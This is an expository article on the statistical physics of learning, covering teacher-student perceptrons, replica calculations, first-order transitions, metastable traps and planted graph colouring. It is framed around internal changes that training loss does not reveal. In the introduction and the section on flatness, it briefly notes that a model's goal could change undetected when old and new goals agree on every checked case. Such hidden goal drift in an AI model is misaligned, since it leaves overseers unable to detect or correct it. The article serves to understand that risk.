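# Abrupt internal changes that training metrics do not show: what the statistical physics of learning predicts

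## Phases, order parameters and what a loss curve can show

The statistical physics of learning treats a neural network as physicists treat a magnet or a glass, as a very large collection of interacting parts whose joint behaviour can be described by a few summary numbers. The parts are atoms in a magnet and weights, the numbers that training changes, in a network. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, trace the modern field to 1982, when John Hopfield proposed a network that stores memories as the resting states of a physical system. Later that decade, Elizabeth Gardner showed how to calculate the volume of all weight settings that fit a given set of examples. Physicists have since used methods derived from her calculation to work out how much data a network needs to learn a rule.

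Large systems have phases. Water molecules can form ice or liquid, and near the freezing point a tiny change in temperature turns one into the other. Simple networks also have phases, including one in which the network has stored its training examples without learning what they have in common, and another in which it has learned the rule behind them.

People who train networks mostly watch the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. A loss curve plots this number against training time or the amount of data. Because the loss is only one summary of a system with many parts, a network can reorganize internally while the loss stays level. Such a reorganization might change the goal a model pursues, so a level curve is weak evidence that nothing important has happened. Working out when such a change is possible requires a few tools from physics.

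### A teacher, a student and a temperature

Measuring exactly how much a network has learned requires knowing the right answer. Real data seldom include it, so theorists build problems where they know it. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) describes one such problem, the teacher-student model. A "teacher" draws hidden weights v at random from some distribution and uses them to label random inputs. A "student" receives the labelled examples but not v, and has to recover v as closely as possible. In the simplest version, both are perceptrons, networks with a single output that is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the weighted sum of the inputs.

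Let the student have N weights and M examples. The theory lets both numbers grow without limit while the sample ratio α = M/N stays fixed, so here α counts examples per adjustable weight. Success then comes down to one number, the overlap between student weights w and teacher weights v:

R = (1/N) Σ wᵢvᵢ

When the weight vectors are normalized, R = 1 means that the student has found the teacher's weights, and R = 0 means that the two are unrelated. R is an order parameter, a single number that summarizes the internal state of a large system. For perceptrons, it also determines the error on new inputs. *Phase transitions of neural networks* (Kinzel, 1997) gives the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new input as arccos(R)/π, which is the angle between their weight vectors as a fraction of a half-turn. The error is 50% at R = 0, the same as guessing, and about 14% at R = 0.9.

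Zdeborová and Krzakala call a teacher-student problem Bayes-optimal when the student has the correct distribution of the teacher's weights and the correct model of how labels arise. The teacher's weights are then statistically indistinguishable from a random draw out of the student's own distribution of candidates. The average overlap between two such draws therefore equals the average overlap with the teacher, so one can calculate the student's success without knowing the teacher's weights. This equality generally fails outside the Bayes-optimal case, and people training large networks on real data have no grounds to assume it.

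That distribution of candidates is the Gibbs posterior:

P(w) = P₀(w) exp(−βE(w)) / Z

E(w) is the total loss on the training examples, and P₀(w) is the weighting of the settings before any data arrive. Z, the partition function, is the sum of the numerator over all possible w, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β is the inverse of a temperature T. At very high temperature, the loss hardly matters and the probabilities stay close to P₀(w). *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) shows that at very low temperature all the probability collects on the settings with the lowest loss. At temperatures in between, both the loss and the initial weighting matter. With β = 1, a setting whose total loss is lower by 3 is about 20 times as probable as another with the same P₀. If E is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, β = 1 gives exactly Bayes's rule.

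It is unclear how well this describes actual training. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assumed a noisy training process that settles into a Gibbs distribution. Most networks today learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that SGD need not settle into a Gibbs distribution, because its noise is stronger in some directions than in others and depends on the weights and the data. Gabrié and colleagues add that effective algorithms do not sample the available solutions evenly and seem to reach those that generalize well disproportionately often. A result about the Gibbs posterior therefore describes which weights are typical at a given loss and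 temperature, but does not necessarily tell us where a particular training run ends.

### Free energy: fit against volume

Most of what the theory predicts comes out of Z, by way of the free energy per weight:

f = −(1/βN) ln Z = e − Ts

Here e is the average loss per weight. The entropy s is roughly the logarithm of the number of weight settings the system can occupy (or of their volume, if the weights are continuous), divided by N. A low free energy can come from a good fit or from very many mediocre settings.

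Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has a sloppy phase with loss 0.30 and entropy 0.60 per weight, and an accurate phase with loss 0.10 and entropy 0.20. At T = 1 the free energies are −0.30 and −0.10, so the sloppy phase is more probable, although every setting in it fits the data worse. At T = 0.2 they are 0.18 and 0.06, so the accurate phase is more probable. The two free energies are equal at T = 0.5. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(NβΔf), where Δf is the gap in free energy, so it grows exponentially with the number of weights. For 1,000 weights at T = 1, the odds in favour of the sloppy phase are about 10⁸⁷ to one.

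*Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020), a study of how networks recover a signal from incomplete measurements, obtains the average loss and the average overlap with the true signal by taking derivatives of the free energy.

It often helps to hold an order parameter at a chosen value and ask what the free energy would be there. Kinzel does this for a student whose weights can only be +1 or −1, in the limit of very noisy training:

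f(R) = α arccos(R)/π − T S(R)

S(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1+R) ln(1+R) + (1−R) ln(1−R)]

The first term is the error multiplied by the number of examples per weight, and it is smallest at R = 1. The second counts the possible weight settings with overlap R. Almost all of the 2ᴺ settings have an overlap near zero with the teacher, so S is largest at R = 0, where it equals ln 2. Only the teacher's setting has R = 1, so S(1) = 0. The system settles at the R where f(R) is lowest, and adding examples makes the first term larger relative to the second.

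### What the replica method computes

Most models are harder to solve than that one. Z depends on the training examples, which are random, and a useful theory should describe what happens with a typical training set. Physicists rely on self-averaging, which means that in a very large system the free energy per weight is the same for almost every draw of the data. They can therefore calculate it by averaging ln Z over the data.

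Averaging Z before taking the logarithm would be much easier, but it can give the wrong answer because a few atypical data sets can dominate the average. Zdeborová and Krzakala illustrate this with a system in which Z equals exp(−βN) with probability 1/N and exp(−2βN) otherwise. Nearly every such system has a free energy of 2, but averaging Z first gives 1.

The replica method gets at the average of the logarithm through an identity:

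ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0

The calculation then goes as follows.

1. Take n to be a whole number. Zⁿ is the partition function of n separate copies, or replicas, of the student, all with the same training examples. In the teacher-student version in *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019), the teacher joins as copy number 0.
2. Average over the examples. The copies were independent of one another, but they share their data, so the averaging couples them. After it, the weights enter only through the overlaps between copies, q(a,b) = (1/N) Σ wᵢ(a)wᵢ(b).
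3. Let N grow. The average becomes an integral of exp(N × something) over the possible overlaps, and the overlaps at which the "something" is stationary determine the result.
4. Guess the pattern of the overlaps. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, gives every pair of different student copies the same overlap q.
5. Take the formula, which holds for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and continue it down to n = 0.

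A sum over a very large number of weight settings can be reduced to a function of a few numbers. For a perceptron that must classify α examples per weight without error, *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) derives a log volume of solutions of the form G₁(q) + αG₂(q). The first term measures the volume available before any data are included, and G₂(q) is the change in log volume for each additional example per weight. The value of q that makes the sum stationary is the typical overlap between two solutions picked at random.

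The identity is exact, but the steps after it are doubtful. Zdeborová and Krzakala call it "risky" to continue a formula from the whole numbers to zero, since many functions agree at every whole number and differ in between. The calculation also takes N to infinity before n goes to zero, while the original problem takes these limits in the opposite order. The symmetric guess can also be false. If the Gibbs posterior splits into separate clusters, two copies may land in the same cluster or in different ones, and a single q cannot describe both cases. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking and have more elaborate guesses for it. It does not occur in Bayes-optimal problems, because there the overlap between copies equals the overlap with the teacher. Finally, the standard calculations assume random inputs with independent components, which photographs and sentences do not have.

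Mathematicians have since proved parts of this, including self-averaging of the free energy for many models. Barbier and colleagues proved the whole replica-symmetric picture for the Bayes-optimal perceptron in 2018, as Gabrié and colleagues report. *The committee machine* (2018), on a type of two-layer network, uses the replica method to guess a formula and then proves it separately by adaptive interpolation. For deeper networks in which all layers grow together, even the non-rigorous calculation remains a major challenge. A "replica result" may therefore be a theorem or a well-tested conjecture, depending on the model.

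### Two branches that cross

Suppose the weight settings fall into two groups, A and B. The partition function is then the sum of two parts, and the total free energy (now for the whole system and in units of T) is

F = −ln(exp(−F_A) + exp(−F_B)) ≈ the smaller of F_A and F_B

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses this approximation for any number of phases. With two phases, the error is at most ln 2, which is negligible compared with quantities that grow with N. So the free energy follows whichever branch is lower. As a control parameter such as the sample size or the noise changes, the branches move at different rates and may cross. At the crossing, the dominant phase changes. The free energy is continuous there because both branches have the same value, but it has a corner. This is a first-order transition, which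 Hohm defines as one where the free energy is continuous everywhere but has no derivative at the transition point.

A function with two minima shows the mechanism. Let m be an order parameter, h a control parameter, and

f(m) = m⁴/4 − m²/2 − hm

At h = 0 there are two equally deep minima, at m = −1 and m = +1, with a hump between them. A positive h makes the right minimum deeper, and a negative h makes the left one deeper. The deepest point is at about m = −1.005 when h = −0.01 and at about m = +1.005 when h = +0.01, and its value is −0.260 in both cases. Between these two values of h, the order parameter jumps from one side to the other, while the lowest free energy only rises to −0.25 and falls back. The slope of the lowest free energy against h changes abruptly, from +1 to −1. This slope always equals some measurable quantity, and the control parameter determines which one, and therefore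 whether the loss has to jump.

In a continuous, or second-order, transition, the order parameter changes without a jump. An example is the free energy f(m) = m⁴/4 − tm²/2, where m is the order parameter and t is the control parameter. For negative t it has a single minimum at m = 0. For positive t that point becomes a local maximum, and two minima move away from it, at plus and minus the square root of t. The order parameter is 0.1 in size at t = 0.01 and 0.2 at t = 0.04, and only the second derivative of the free energy jumps at the transition. The old state itself becomes unstable, with no competing minimum elsewhere. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) describes an onset of learning that appears to be of this kind in restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer networks that model a probability distribution. Below the threshold the student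 has no overlap with the teacher's patterns, and learning begins where that state becomes unstable.

A continuous transition also has warning signs. As the system approaches it, the valley around the minimum flattens, so the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances and its fluctuations grow. A first-order transition may have no such signs, because the valley the system occupies can keep its shape up to the crossing and beyond.

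Strictly, both kinds exist only when N is infinite, because every curve is smooth in a finite system. Hohm gives the example of a bucket of water, which still freezes although it contains only about 10²⁵ molecules. For the two-minimum function with N = 1,000 and T = 1, changing h by 0.003 moves the odds between the two sides from 20 to 1 against to 20 to 1 in favour. With ten weights, the same shift takes a change of 0.3, and a physicist would call this more gradual shift a cross-over.

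### Metastable states, spinodals and hysteresis

The best phase changes at the crossing, but a system in the old phase may stay there. Just after h turns positive, the left-hand valley of the two-minimum function is no longer the lowest, but the system still has to cross the hump to leave it. A phase that still traps the system when it is no longer the best is called a metastable state. The escape time grows exponentially with N times the height of the barrier. At h = 0 the barrier is 0.25 per weight, so with 100 weights at T = 1 the escape time contains a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

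As h grows, the left-hand valley becomes shallower, and it disappears at h ≈ 0.385. This is a spinodal, a value of the control parameter at which a metastable state appears or vanishes. A system that has stayed on the left until then moves to the right-hand valley, so m jumps from about −0.58 to about 1.15 and the free energy drops from 0.08 to −0.67. The free energy therefore passes smoothly through the crossing only if the system always occupies the best phase. If the system is trapped, the change comes later and the free energy drops abruptly. When h is decreased again, the right-hand valley lasts until h ≈ −0.385. Between the two spinodals, the system's state depends on its history, an effect called hysteresis. Kinzel's perceptron behaves similarly. The lower of its two minima becomes the higher one at βα = 1.69, but it survives until 2.08.

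For learning, this means that an algorithm may fail even when it has enough data. Zdeborová and Krzakala describe three regimes. When α is low, the examples do not contain enough information for any algorithm to succeed. When α is high, efficient algorithms succeed. Problems with a first-order transition often have a hard regime in between, where the informed phase has the lower free energy but an algorithm that starts from a random guess stays in the uninformed phase. Some problems never become easy. In a model where each constraint involves three variables, the uninformed state is locally stable at every positive temperature, so cooling does not move the system out of it.

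Calculations for networks with more than one layer give similar results. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) identifies a hard phase in which methods that sample the posterior converge exponentially slowly. In *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* (2018), the best overlap with the teacher jumps from zero to a nonzero value once α passes a threshold. The zero-overlap solution, in which the student memorizes the training examples, remains metastable past the threshold, so the paper calls the jump "only theoretically possible".

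### Transitions in sample size and transitions in time

In all these calculations the control parameter is the number of examples, the noise, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or the mix of the training data. Each value of that setting has its own equilibrium, as if someone had trained a new network at that value for as long as it took to settle. A training curve instead records how one network changes over time, usually under fixed settings.

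Chen and colleagues distinguish Bayesian phase transitions from dynamical ones. A Bayesian transition happens at a critical sample size, where most of the posterior probability moves from one region of weight space to another. A dynamical transition happens during a training run, when the weights stay near one critical point of the loss, producing a plateau, and later move near a different one. Chen and colleagues stress that either can occur without the other, since the two regions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier. In their experiments on a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, the posterior moved from one arrangement of the weights to another at a sample size between 600 and 700, but they never observed SGD making that move. They conjecture that the transitions SGD makes have Bayesian counterparts, which is a weaker claim than that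 the two coincide.

A sudden drop in a training curve is therefore poor evidence of a first-order transition. It may be a late escape from a metastable state, or the end of a slow passage near a saddle, a point where the loss is level to first order but decreases in some directions. A slow passage near a saddle requires no competition between phases. Conversely, a proof that the posterior jumps at a certain sample size does not establish when, or whether, a given run will show a corresponding change.

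### Four meanings of "flat"

"The loss stayed flat" can mean several things, and they leave different amounts of room for hidden change. (None of them is the "flat minimum" of the machine-learning literature, which refers to how slowly the loss rises as one moves the weights away from a solution.)

| What stays constant | What can still change |
|---|---|
| Training loss | Held-out loss and the answers to new inputs |
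| Held-out loss | Which inputs the network gets wrong |
| Outputs on the training distribution | Outputs on inputs that the distribution never produces |
| Outputs on every input | The weights and the internal computation |

Constant training loss is the weakest of the four. In grokking, accuracy on held-out examples rises long after the network has fitted its training data, so the training loss can be nearly flat while the network goes from memorizing to generalizing.

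Held-out loss is an average over new examples from the training distribution, so it can hide differences on individual examples. For instance, two yes-or-no classifiers that each get 10% of inputs wrong, with no errors in common, disagree on 20% of inputs.

Under the third, stricter meaning, the network gives the same answer before and after the change to every input that the training distribution can produce. If all the red objects in a dataset are round and all the blue ones are square, a network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape agree on every training and test example. They would disagree on a red square. A change in a model's goal could go unnoticed in the same way, if the old and new goals lead to the same actions in every case the developers check.

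Under the fourth meaning, no possible input reveals a difference. Some such changes are trivial. Huang and Deng describe two symmetries of the weights that leave the function unchanged. One can exchange hidden units along with their connections, and in networks with common activation functions such as ReLU, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out. An order parameter defined on the raw weights, such as the overlap of the student's first hidden unit with the teacher's first, may still move, so one has to rule out these symmetries as the cause before calling the movement a transition. Other changes are substantive, as when a network replaces one procedure with another that gives identical results, and only examining the weights or the internal activity could detect them.

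If a model's outputs stay constant on every input, the other three kinds of flatness follow. Constant outputs on the training distribution are enough to keep both losses constant, but either loss can stay constant while the other changes. With weight decay, the quantity that training minimizes also includes a penalty on the weights, so it can change even when every output stays the same.

With these distinctions, we can ask three questions about any model or experiment: what jumps, what stays flat (and in which of the four senses), and what is the control parameter? For Kinzel's student, the overlap R with the teacher jumps, and the control parameter is βα, the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. The held-out error equals arccos(R)/π, so it cannot stay flat when R jumps.

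## The perceptron with binary weights

In Kinzel's model the noise is so strong that a student gets training examples wrong as often as new ones. Without noise, the two error rates differ. Suppose the student is again a perceptron with weights of +1 or −1, its teacher is of the same kind, and α is again the number of training examples per weight. The student is now drawn at random from all the weight settings that classify every training example correctly. This distribution is the Gibbs posterior at zero temperature. The teacher's own weights are always one such setting.

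With no data, the student's held-out error is 50%. It declines gradually to about 26% as α grows, then drops to zero at α ≈ 1.245 and stays there. Györgyi (1990) and Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung's *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) both described this jump. It is probably the oldest clear case of a first-order transition in the learning of a rule, and a counting argument provides most of the derivation.

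### Counting the students that fit

A student with overlap R differs from the teacher in a fraction (1−R)/2 of its weights. The number of such students is the number of ways to choose which weights differ, which for large N is about exp(N S(R)), where S(R) is the entropy from Kinzel's free energy.

Each of these students disagrees with the teacher on a random example with probability arccos(R)/π. Since the examples are independent, it fits all αN of them with probability (1 − arccos(R)/π) to the power αN. Multiplying the number of students by this probability gives the expected number that fit everything. Its logarithm per weight is

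a(R) = S(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)

Physicists call this an annealed calculation because it averages the number of fitting students over data sets before taking the logarithm. The expected number of fitting students grows exponentially with N where a(R) is positive and shrinks exponentially where a(R) is negative.

| Overlap R | Held-out error | a(R) at α = 1.0 | a(R) at α = 1.3 | a(R) at α = 1.5 |
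|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.000 | −0.208 | −0.347 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.132 | −0.023 | −0.126 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.157 | 0.035 | −0.046 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.131 | 0.043 | −0.015 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.044 | −0.003 | −0.034 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | −0.015 | −0.028 | −0.038 |

For any given R, a(R) reaches zero when

α = S(R) / (−ln(1 − arccos(R)/π))

This value rises from 1 at R = 0 to 1.39 at R = 0.5, peaks at 1.448 near R = 0.70, then falls to 1.28 at R = 0.9 and to zero as R approaches 1. When α exceeds 1.448, a(R) is therefore negative at every R below 1. With 1,000 weights and α = 1.5, the expected number of fitting students is less than one in a million even at R = 0.7, near the peak.

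Very close to the teacher, a(R) approaches zero, so that region needs a separate check. A student with one wrong weight has an error of about 2/(π√N), so it gets roughly 2α√N/π of the training examples wrong. For N = 1,000 and α = 1.3, that is about 26 mistakes. The chance that such a student makes no mistakes is about 3 in a trillion, and there are only 1,000 such students. A small step away from the teacher therefore reduces the chance of fitting all the examples by a much larger factor than it increases the number of students.

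This leaves a gap around the teacher. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues locate it using the two points where a(R) crosses zero, which at α = 1 correspond to errors of about 8% and 50%. In a large system, practically every student that fits the examples, other than the teacher, has an error between these two values. A student cannot approach the teacher through a series of fitting students with ever lower error, because none has an error between zero and about 8%.

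The gap disappears when the weights are continuous. The volume of weight vectors at overlap R then scales as (1−R²)^(N/2), so ½ ln(1−R²) replaces S(R). That term goes to minus infinity as R approaches 1, so the best R stays below 1 at every α. In this version of the calculation, the error is about 1/α at large α. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1991) likewise describes learning as gradual with continuous weights and sudden only in its two models with discrete weights.

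### Why the true threshold is lower

The annealed threshold is 1.448, higher than the replica method's 1.245, because the annealed calculation averages the number of fitting students instead of its logarithm. At α = 1.245 and N = 1,000, the annealed formula gives about 10²⁸ fitting students, while a typical data set leaves hardly any besides the teacher. The average is so high because a few unusual data sets have enormous numbers of fitting students. These data sets exist because students with a high overlap give mostly the same answers, so if one fits all the examples, many of the others probably do too.

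The average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, treat the annealed result as an upper bound and use replicas to compute the typical number of students that fit the data. The logarithm of that number per weight, the entropy, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when there are no data, because all 2ᴺ settings qualify. It decreases as α grows and reaches zero at α = 1.245. The teacher's entropy is zero at every α because the teacher is a single setting. The two branches therefore cross at α = 1.245, which makes the transition first-order. Solving their equations at the crossing gives R ≈ 0.69 just below this α and R = 1 just above it.

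The threshold also cannot be lower than N examples, because identifying the teacher means determining N one-bit weights and each yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. The perceptron needs about a quarter more than that minimum because a student that has learned something can partly predict the next label, which then carries less than one bit.

### From calculation to proof

The first proofs covered values of α well above the threshold. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that at α = 2.0821 the probability that any student other than the teacher fits the data goes to zero as N grows. Their numerical results suggested that the same holds down to about 1.5. Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, extended the proof down to 1.44797, the annealed value. The expected number of other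 students that fit the data shrinks exponentially in √N above this value, the rate one would expect from students with one wrong weight, while at or below it the expected number grows exponentially in N.

If the expected number of other students is close to zero, then almost every data set has none. But the expected number can be huge even when a typical data set has none, so Lyuu and Rivin's theorem does not settle what happens below 1.448.

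Haussler and colleagues extended the counting argument to the whole learning curve, for any algorithm that returns a student without training errors. They compared it with the standard bounds of learning theory, which guarantee perfect generalization only after about N^(3/2) examples. For a million weights, that means a billion examples, compared with 1.4 million from the counting argument. The standard bounds treat all students above a given error alike, while the counting argument uses the fact that the worst ones are eliminated first. They also report that a computer search through every weight setting of networks with up to 32 weights agrees with the replica threshold of 1.245.

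*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) supplied the missing proof of the replica formula. The proof covers a large family of models in which each output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, including the binary perceptron. It assumes a Bayes-optimal student and inputs with independent random components. Barbier and colleagues evaluated the formula numerically and put the jump at 1.249. The third decimal depends on numerical integration, for which they did not derive formal error bounds.

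### What the training error shows

At zero temperature, the student below the threshold is one of exponentially many weight settings that fit the data, and above the threshold it has the same weights as the teacher. The training error is zero in both cases, so a plot of it against α is flat and does not show the jump. This is the weakest of the four kinds of flatness.

Other information from the training set is not much help either. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), typical fitting students are isolated from one another at every α. The teacher is isolated too, and only its performance on new inputs distinguishes it from them. Examining the region of weight space immediately around a fitting student therefore would not show whether it had found the rule.

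At positive temperature, the training error does jump. The annealed calculation needs only one change. If every mistake on a training example multiplies a student's weight in the posterior by exp(−β), then an example contributes 1 with probability 1 − ε and exp(−β) with probability ε, where ε = arccos(R)/π. The second term of a(R) becomes

α ln(1 − (1 − exp(−β)) ε)

The teacher still scores exactly zero. At T = 1, the other branch's score falls to zero at α ≈ 2.43, where R ≈ 0.65. Just before the transition, the student gets 27% of new examples and 12% of its training examples wrong, and just after it, both error rates are zero. In Kinzel's limit of very strong noise, both error rates fall together from about 30% to zero.

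This follows from the formula f = e − Ts. The two phases have the same free energy at the crossing, so their losses differ by T times the difference in their entropies. The student can occupy exponentially many settings below the transition but only one above it. The entropy is therefore higher below the transition, and so is the loss unless T is zero.

Seung and colleagues compared the annealed formula with the replica theory in 1992 and found it a very good approximation when the student can represent the teacher's rule. When the student cannot, the formula generally fails, and a student at a higher temperature may even generalize better than one at a lower temperature. The jump in generalization also depends on the form of the output. In the 1991 paper, a student with discrete weights and a yes-or-no output jumps to perfect generalization at every temperature, while one with a linear output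 jumps only at low temperature, and to good rather than perfect generalization.

### Stuck above the threshold

Above the transition at 1.245, the data determine the teacher's weights, and with unlimited computing time one could find them by trying all 2ᴺ settings and keeping the one that fits. This is infeasible at 1,000 weights, so a practical algorithm has to improve its student step by step, and it may get stuck in the old phase even above the threshold. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that, for data sets of intermediate size, perfect generalization coexists with a metastable spin glass, a state with many separate valleys and no bias toward the teacher.

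Barbier and colleagues calculate the value of α at which this trap ends for approximate message passing, the best efficient method they know for this problem. The algorithm keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight and repeatedly updates both using the examples. In a very large system, a short recursion predicts its progress exactly. The current overlap R determines how much the algorithm learns from the examples, which determines the next overlap. The recursion stops changing where the replica free energy is stationary as a function of R. Starting from no knowledge, R therefore rises only until it reaches the poorly generalizing state, even if the teacher has the lower free energy. At α ≈ 1.493 that state disappears, and the algorithm reaches R = 1.

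Between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight, the examples determine the teacher but message passing cannot find it. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that could, and they tended to think that none exists, though they had no proof. The upper limit is a spinodal that physicists of Györgyi's generation had already calculated, but they had not connected it to algorithms.

Methods that imitate cooling do worse than message passing. Catania, Decelle and Seoane (2023), in *The Copycat Perceptron*, trained students with 2,001 weights by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the weights and gradually accepts fewer of those that increase the loss. Their loss also counts how far each wrong answer is from the boundary. They cooled very slowly and repeated each run with 100 different teachers. A single student found the teacher only when α reached about 1.6, well past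 the point where message passing succeeds. Their theory had predicted 1.56, and an older replica calculation puts the end of the frozen metastable states at 1.628. Catania and colleagues say it is not yet clear how the two values are related.

They also trained several students on the same examples, with an added term that rewards the students for resembling one another. These groups found the teacher at α close to 1.49. With the same data and teacher, the visible jump can thus move by about 0.1 examples per weight depending on the search method, so a jump seen at 1.6 reflects the algorithm as much as the data.

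Above the threshold, training error can show that a student is trapped. Only the teacher fits every example there, so a trapped student must make some training errors, as Catania and colleagues' annealed students did. If the experimenter knows that a perfect student exists, a loss that settles above zero is evidence that the search got stuck. But training error does not reveal the transition itself, because a student that has escaped has zero training error, just like the memorizing students at lower α.

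### The parity machine

Before the jump, the binary perceptron's weights are already correlated with the teacher's, whereas a parity machine's weights may not be. *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* describes a parity machine with K hidden units, each of which receives a separate share of the inputs. The output is the sign of the product of the hidden units' weighted sums, so changing the sign of any one sum reverses the output.

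The counting argument carries over. Let all weights be +1 or −1, let α count examples per weight over the whole network, and suppose that each hidden unit has the same overlap R with its counterpart in the teacher. Student and teacher give the same answer when an even number of hidden units disagree. This happens with probability ½[1 + (1 − 2ε)ᴷ], where ε is again arccos(R)/π, so

a(R) = S(R) + α ln(½[1 + (1 − 2 arccos(R)/π)ᴷ])

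At R = 0, this equals (1 − α) ln 2, so each example halves the number of students that fit, as expected if they can only guess the next label. At R = 1 it is zero. With two or more hidden units, it is highest at R = 0 for every α below 1, and for α above 1 it is negative for every R between 0 and 1. The overlap therefore jumps from zero to one at α = 1, and the held-out error drops from 50% to zero. This happens at N examples, the fewest that could carry the N bits needed. A few copies of the teacher with pairs of hidden units reversed in sign are equally good.

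Whether the student can leave the memorizing state at R = 0 depends on the number of hidden units, K. For small R, moving towards the teacher lowers the entropy by R²/2 and improves the fit by about α(2R/π)ᴷ. With two hidden units, both terms are quadratic, and the state at R = 0 becomes unstable at α = π²/8, or about 1.23. With three or more, the loss of entropy outweighs the improvement in fit when R is small enough, so the state remains locally stable however many examples there are. The jamming paper, whose machines have continuous weights, predicts that a student leaves the memorizing phase only once that phase is unstable. By that criterion, a student with three hidden units that improves in small steps would go on memorizing indefinitely. Learning is easier in networks that add up their hidden units' answers, since they can learn a rough average of the rule before the units specialize.

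A single unit can behave in much the same way if its output ignores the sign of the weighted sum. Barbier and colleagues study one that outputs +1 when the sum is far from zero in either direction and −1 otherwise. When the cut-off makes both outputs equally common, the best possible performance goes from guessing to perfect at α = 1. Message passing is no better than guessing up to α = 1.36, and finds the rule perfectly only from about α = 1.566.

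In all of these machines, the jump at zero temperature appears in held-out error but not in training error, and a small test is enough to detect it. A perceptron student just below its threshold, with an error of 26%, would get all of twenty new examples right only about once in 400 attempts. A parity student that has only memorized its data would get all of ten right about once in 1,000.

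## Graph colouring with a planted solution

Graph colouring has a transition that does not appear in training or held-out error, and the energy, entropy and free energy also stay smooth there. The problem involves no neural network, but it is one of the few for which physicists have calculated in detail how a set of solutions breaks apart.

A graph consists of N points (vertices) and edges that join some pairs of them. A proper colouring gives each vertex one of q colours so that every edge joins two different colours. The energy of a colouring is the number of edges that break this rule, so it corresponds to the training loss. The control parameter is the average degree c, the average number of edges at a vertex.

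In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) gave every vertex a random colour and then placed edges at random between vertices of different colours, so this "planted" colouring is proper. Recovering it from the graph alone is a teacher-student problem. The planted colouring corresponds to the teacher's weights, and each edge is a training example showing that two vertices have different colours. The sample ratio α is here the number of edges per vertex, c/2, where c is the average degree.

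If the student knows how the graph was generated, the problem is Bayes-optimal, and at zero temperature the Gibbs posterior gives all proper colourings practically equal probability. The names of the colours carry no information, so with five colours the student can at best find one of 120 equivalent versions of the planted colouring. The student's colouring can be tested on new edges placed in the same way. A colouring unrelated to the planted one gives both ends the same colour on a fifth of these edges.

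### Four thresholds for five colours

A cluster is roughly a group of proper colourings that can be reached from one another by recolouring a few vertices at a time, keeping the colouring proper at every step. Zdeborová and Krząkała (2007), in *Phase Transitions in the Coloring of Random Graphs*, calculated how the clusters change with c in random graphs without a planted colouring. The 2009 paper showed that the same thresholds apply to graphs with a planted colouring, and added a fourth at c = 16.

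| Average degree c | Proper colourings | Typical proper colouring | Message passing from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.84 | Almost all in one cluster | Unrelated to the planted one | Learns nothing |
| 12.84 to 13.23 | Exponentially many clusters | Unrelated to the planted one | Learns nothing |
| 13.23 to 13.67 | Most in the planted cluster | Resembles the planted one | Learns nothing |
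| 13.67 to 16 | All in the planted cluster | Resembles the planted one | Learns nothing |
| Above 16 | All in the planted cluster | Resembles the planted one | Finds the planted cluster |

At the clustering threshold, c_d = 12.837, the single large cluster splits into a number of clusters that grows exponentially with N. The cluster containing the planted colouring is about as large as the other typical clusters, so it holds only a tiny share of the colourings.

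Each added edge rules out about a fifth of all proper colourings. It rules out a smaller share of the colourings in the planted cluster, because these partly agree with the planted colouring, which no edge violates. The total number of proper colourings therefore shrinks faster than the planted cluster does, and from c_c = 13.23 onward the planted cluster contains more colourings than all other clusters combined. This is a first-order transition like the one in the binary perceptron. At the transition, a student drawn from the posterior suddenly starts to resemble the teacher, and its error on new edges drops below 20%.

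Graphs without a planted colouring also change at c_c. *The condensation phase transition in random graph coloring* (2014) explains that each cluster holds an exponentially small share of the solutions below c_c, while relatively few clusters hold a constant share above it. At c_s = 13.669, the last colourings outside the planted cluster disappear, and a random graph without a planted colouring no longer has any valid colouring.

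The threshold at c_l = 16 concerns belief propagation, a form of message passing that repeatedly updates each vertex's colour probabilities from those of its neighbours. If it starts with no information, every colour has probability 1/5 at every vertex. If each vertex instead starts with a small bias ε towards its planted colour, it has a bias of −ε/4 for each of the other four. A neighbour's bias towards a colour lowers that colour's probability at the vertex by a quarter of the bias. The neighbours of a vertex planted red are not red, so each has a bias of −ε/4 for red and adds ε/16 to the vertex's probability of being red. With c neighbours the new bias is cε/16, which exceeds ε only if c is above 16. For q colours the same argument gives c_l = (q−1)².

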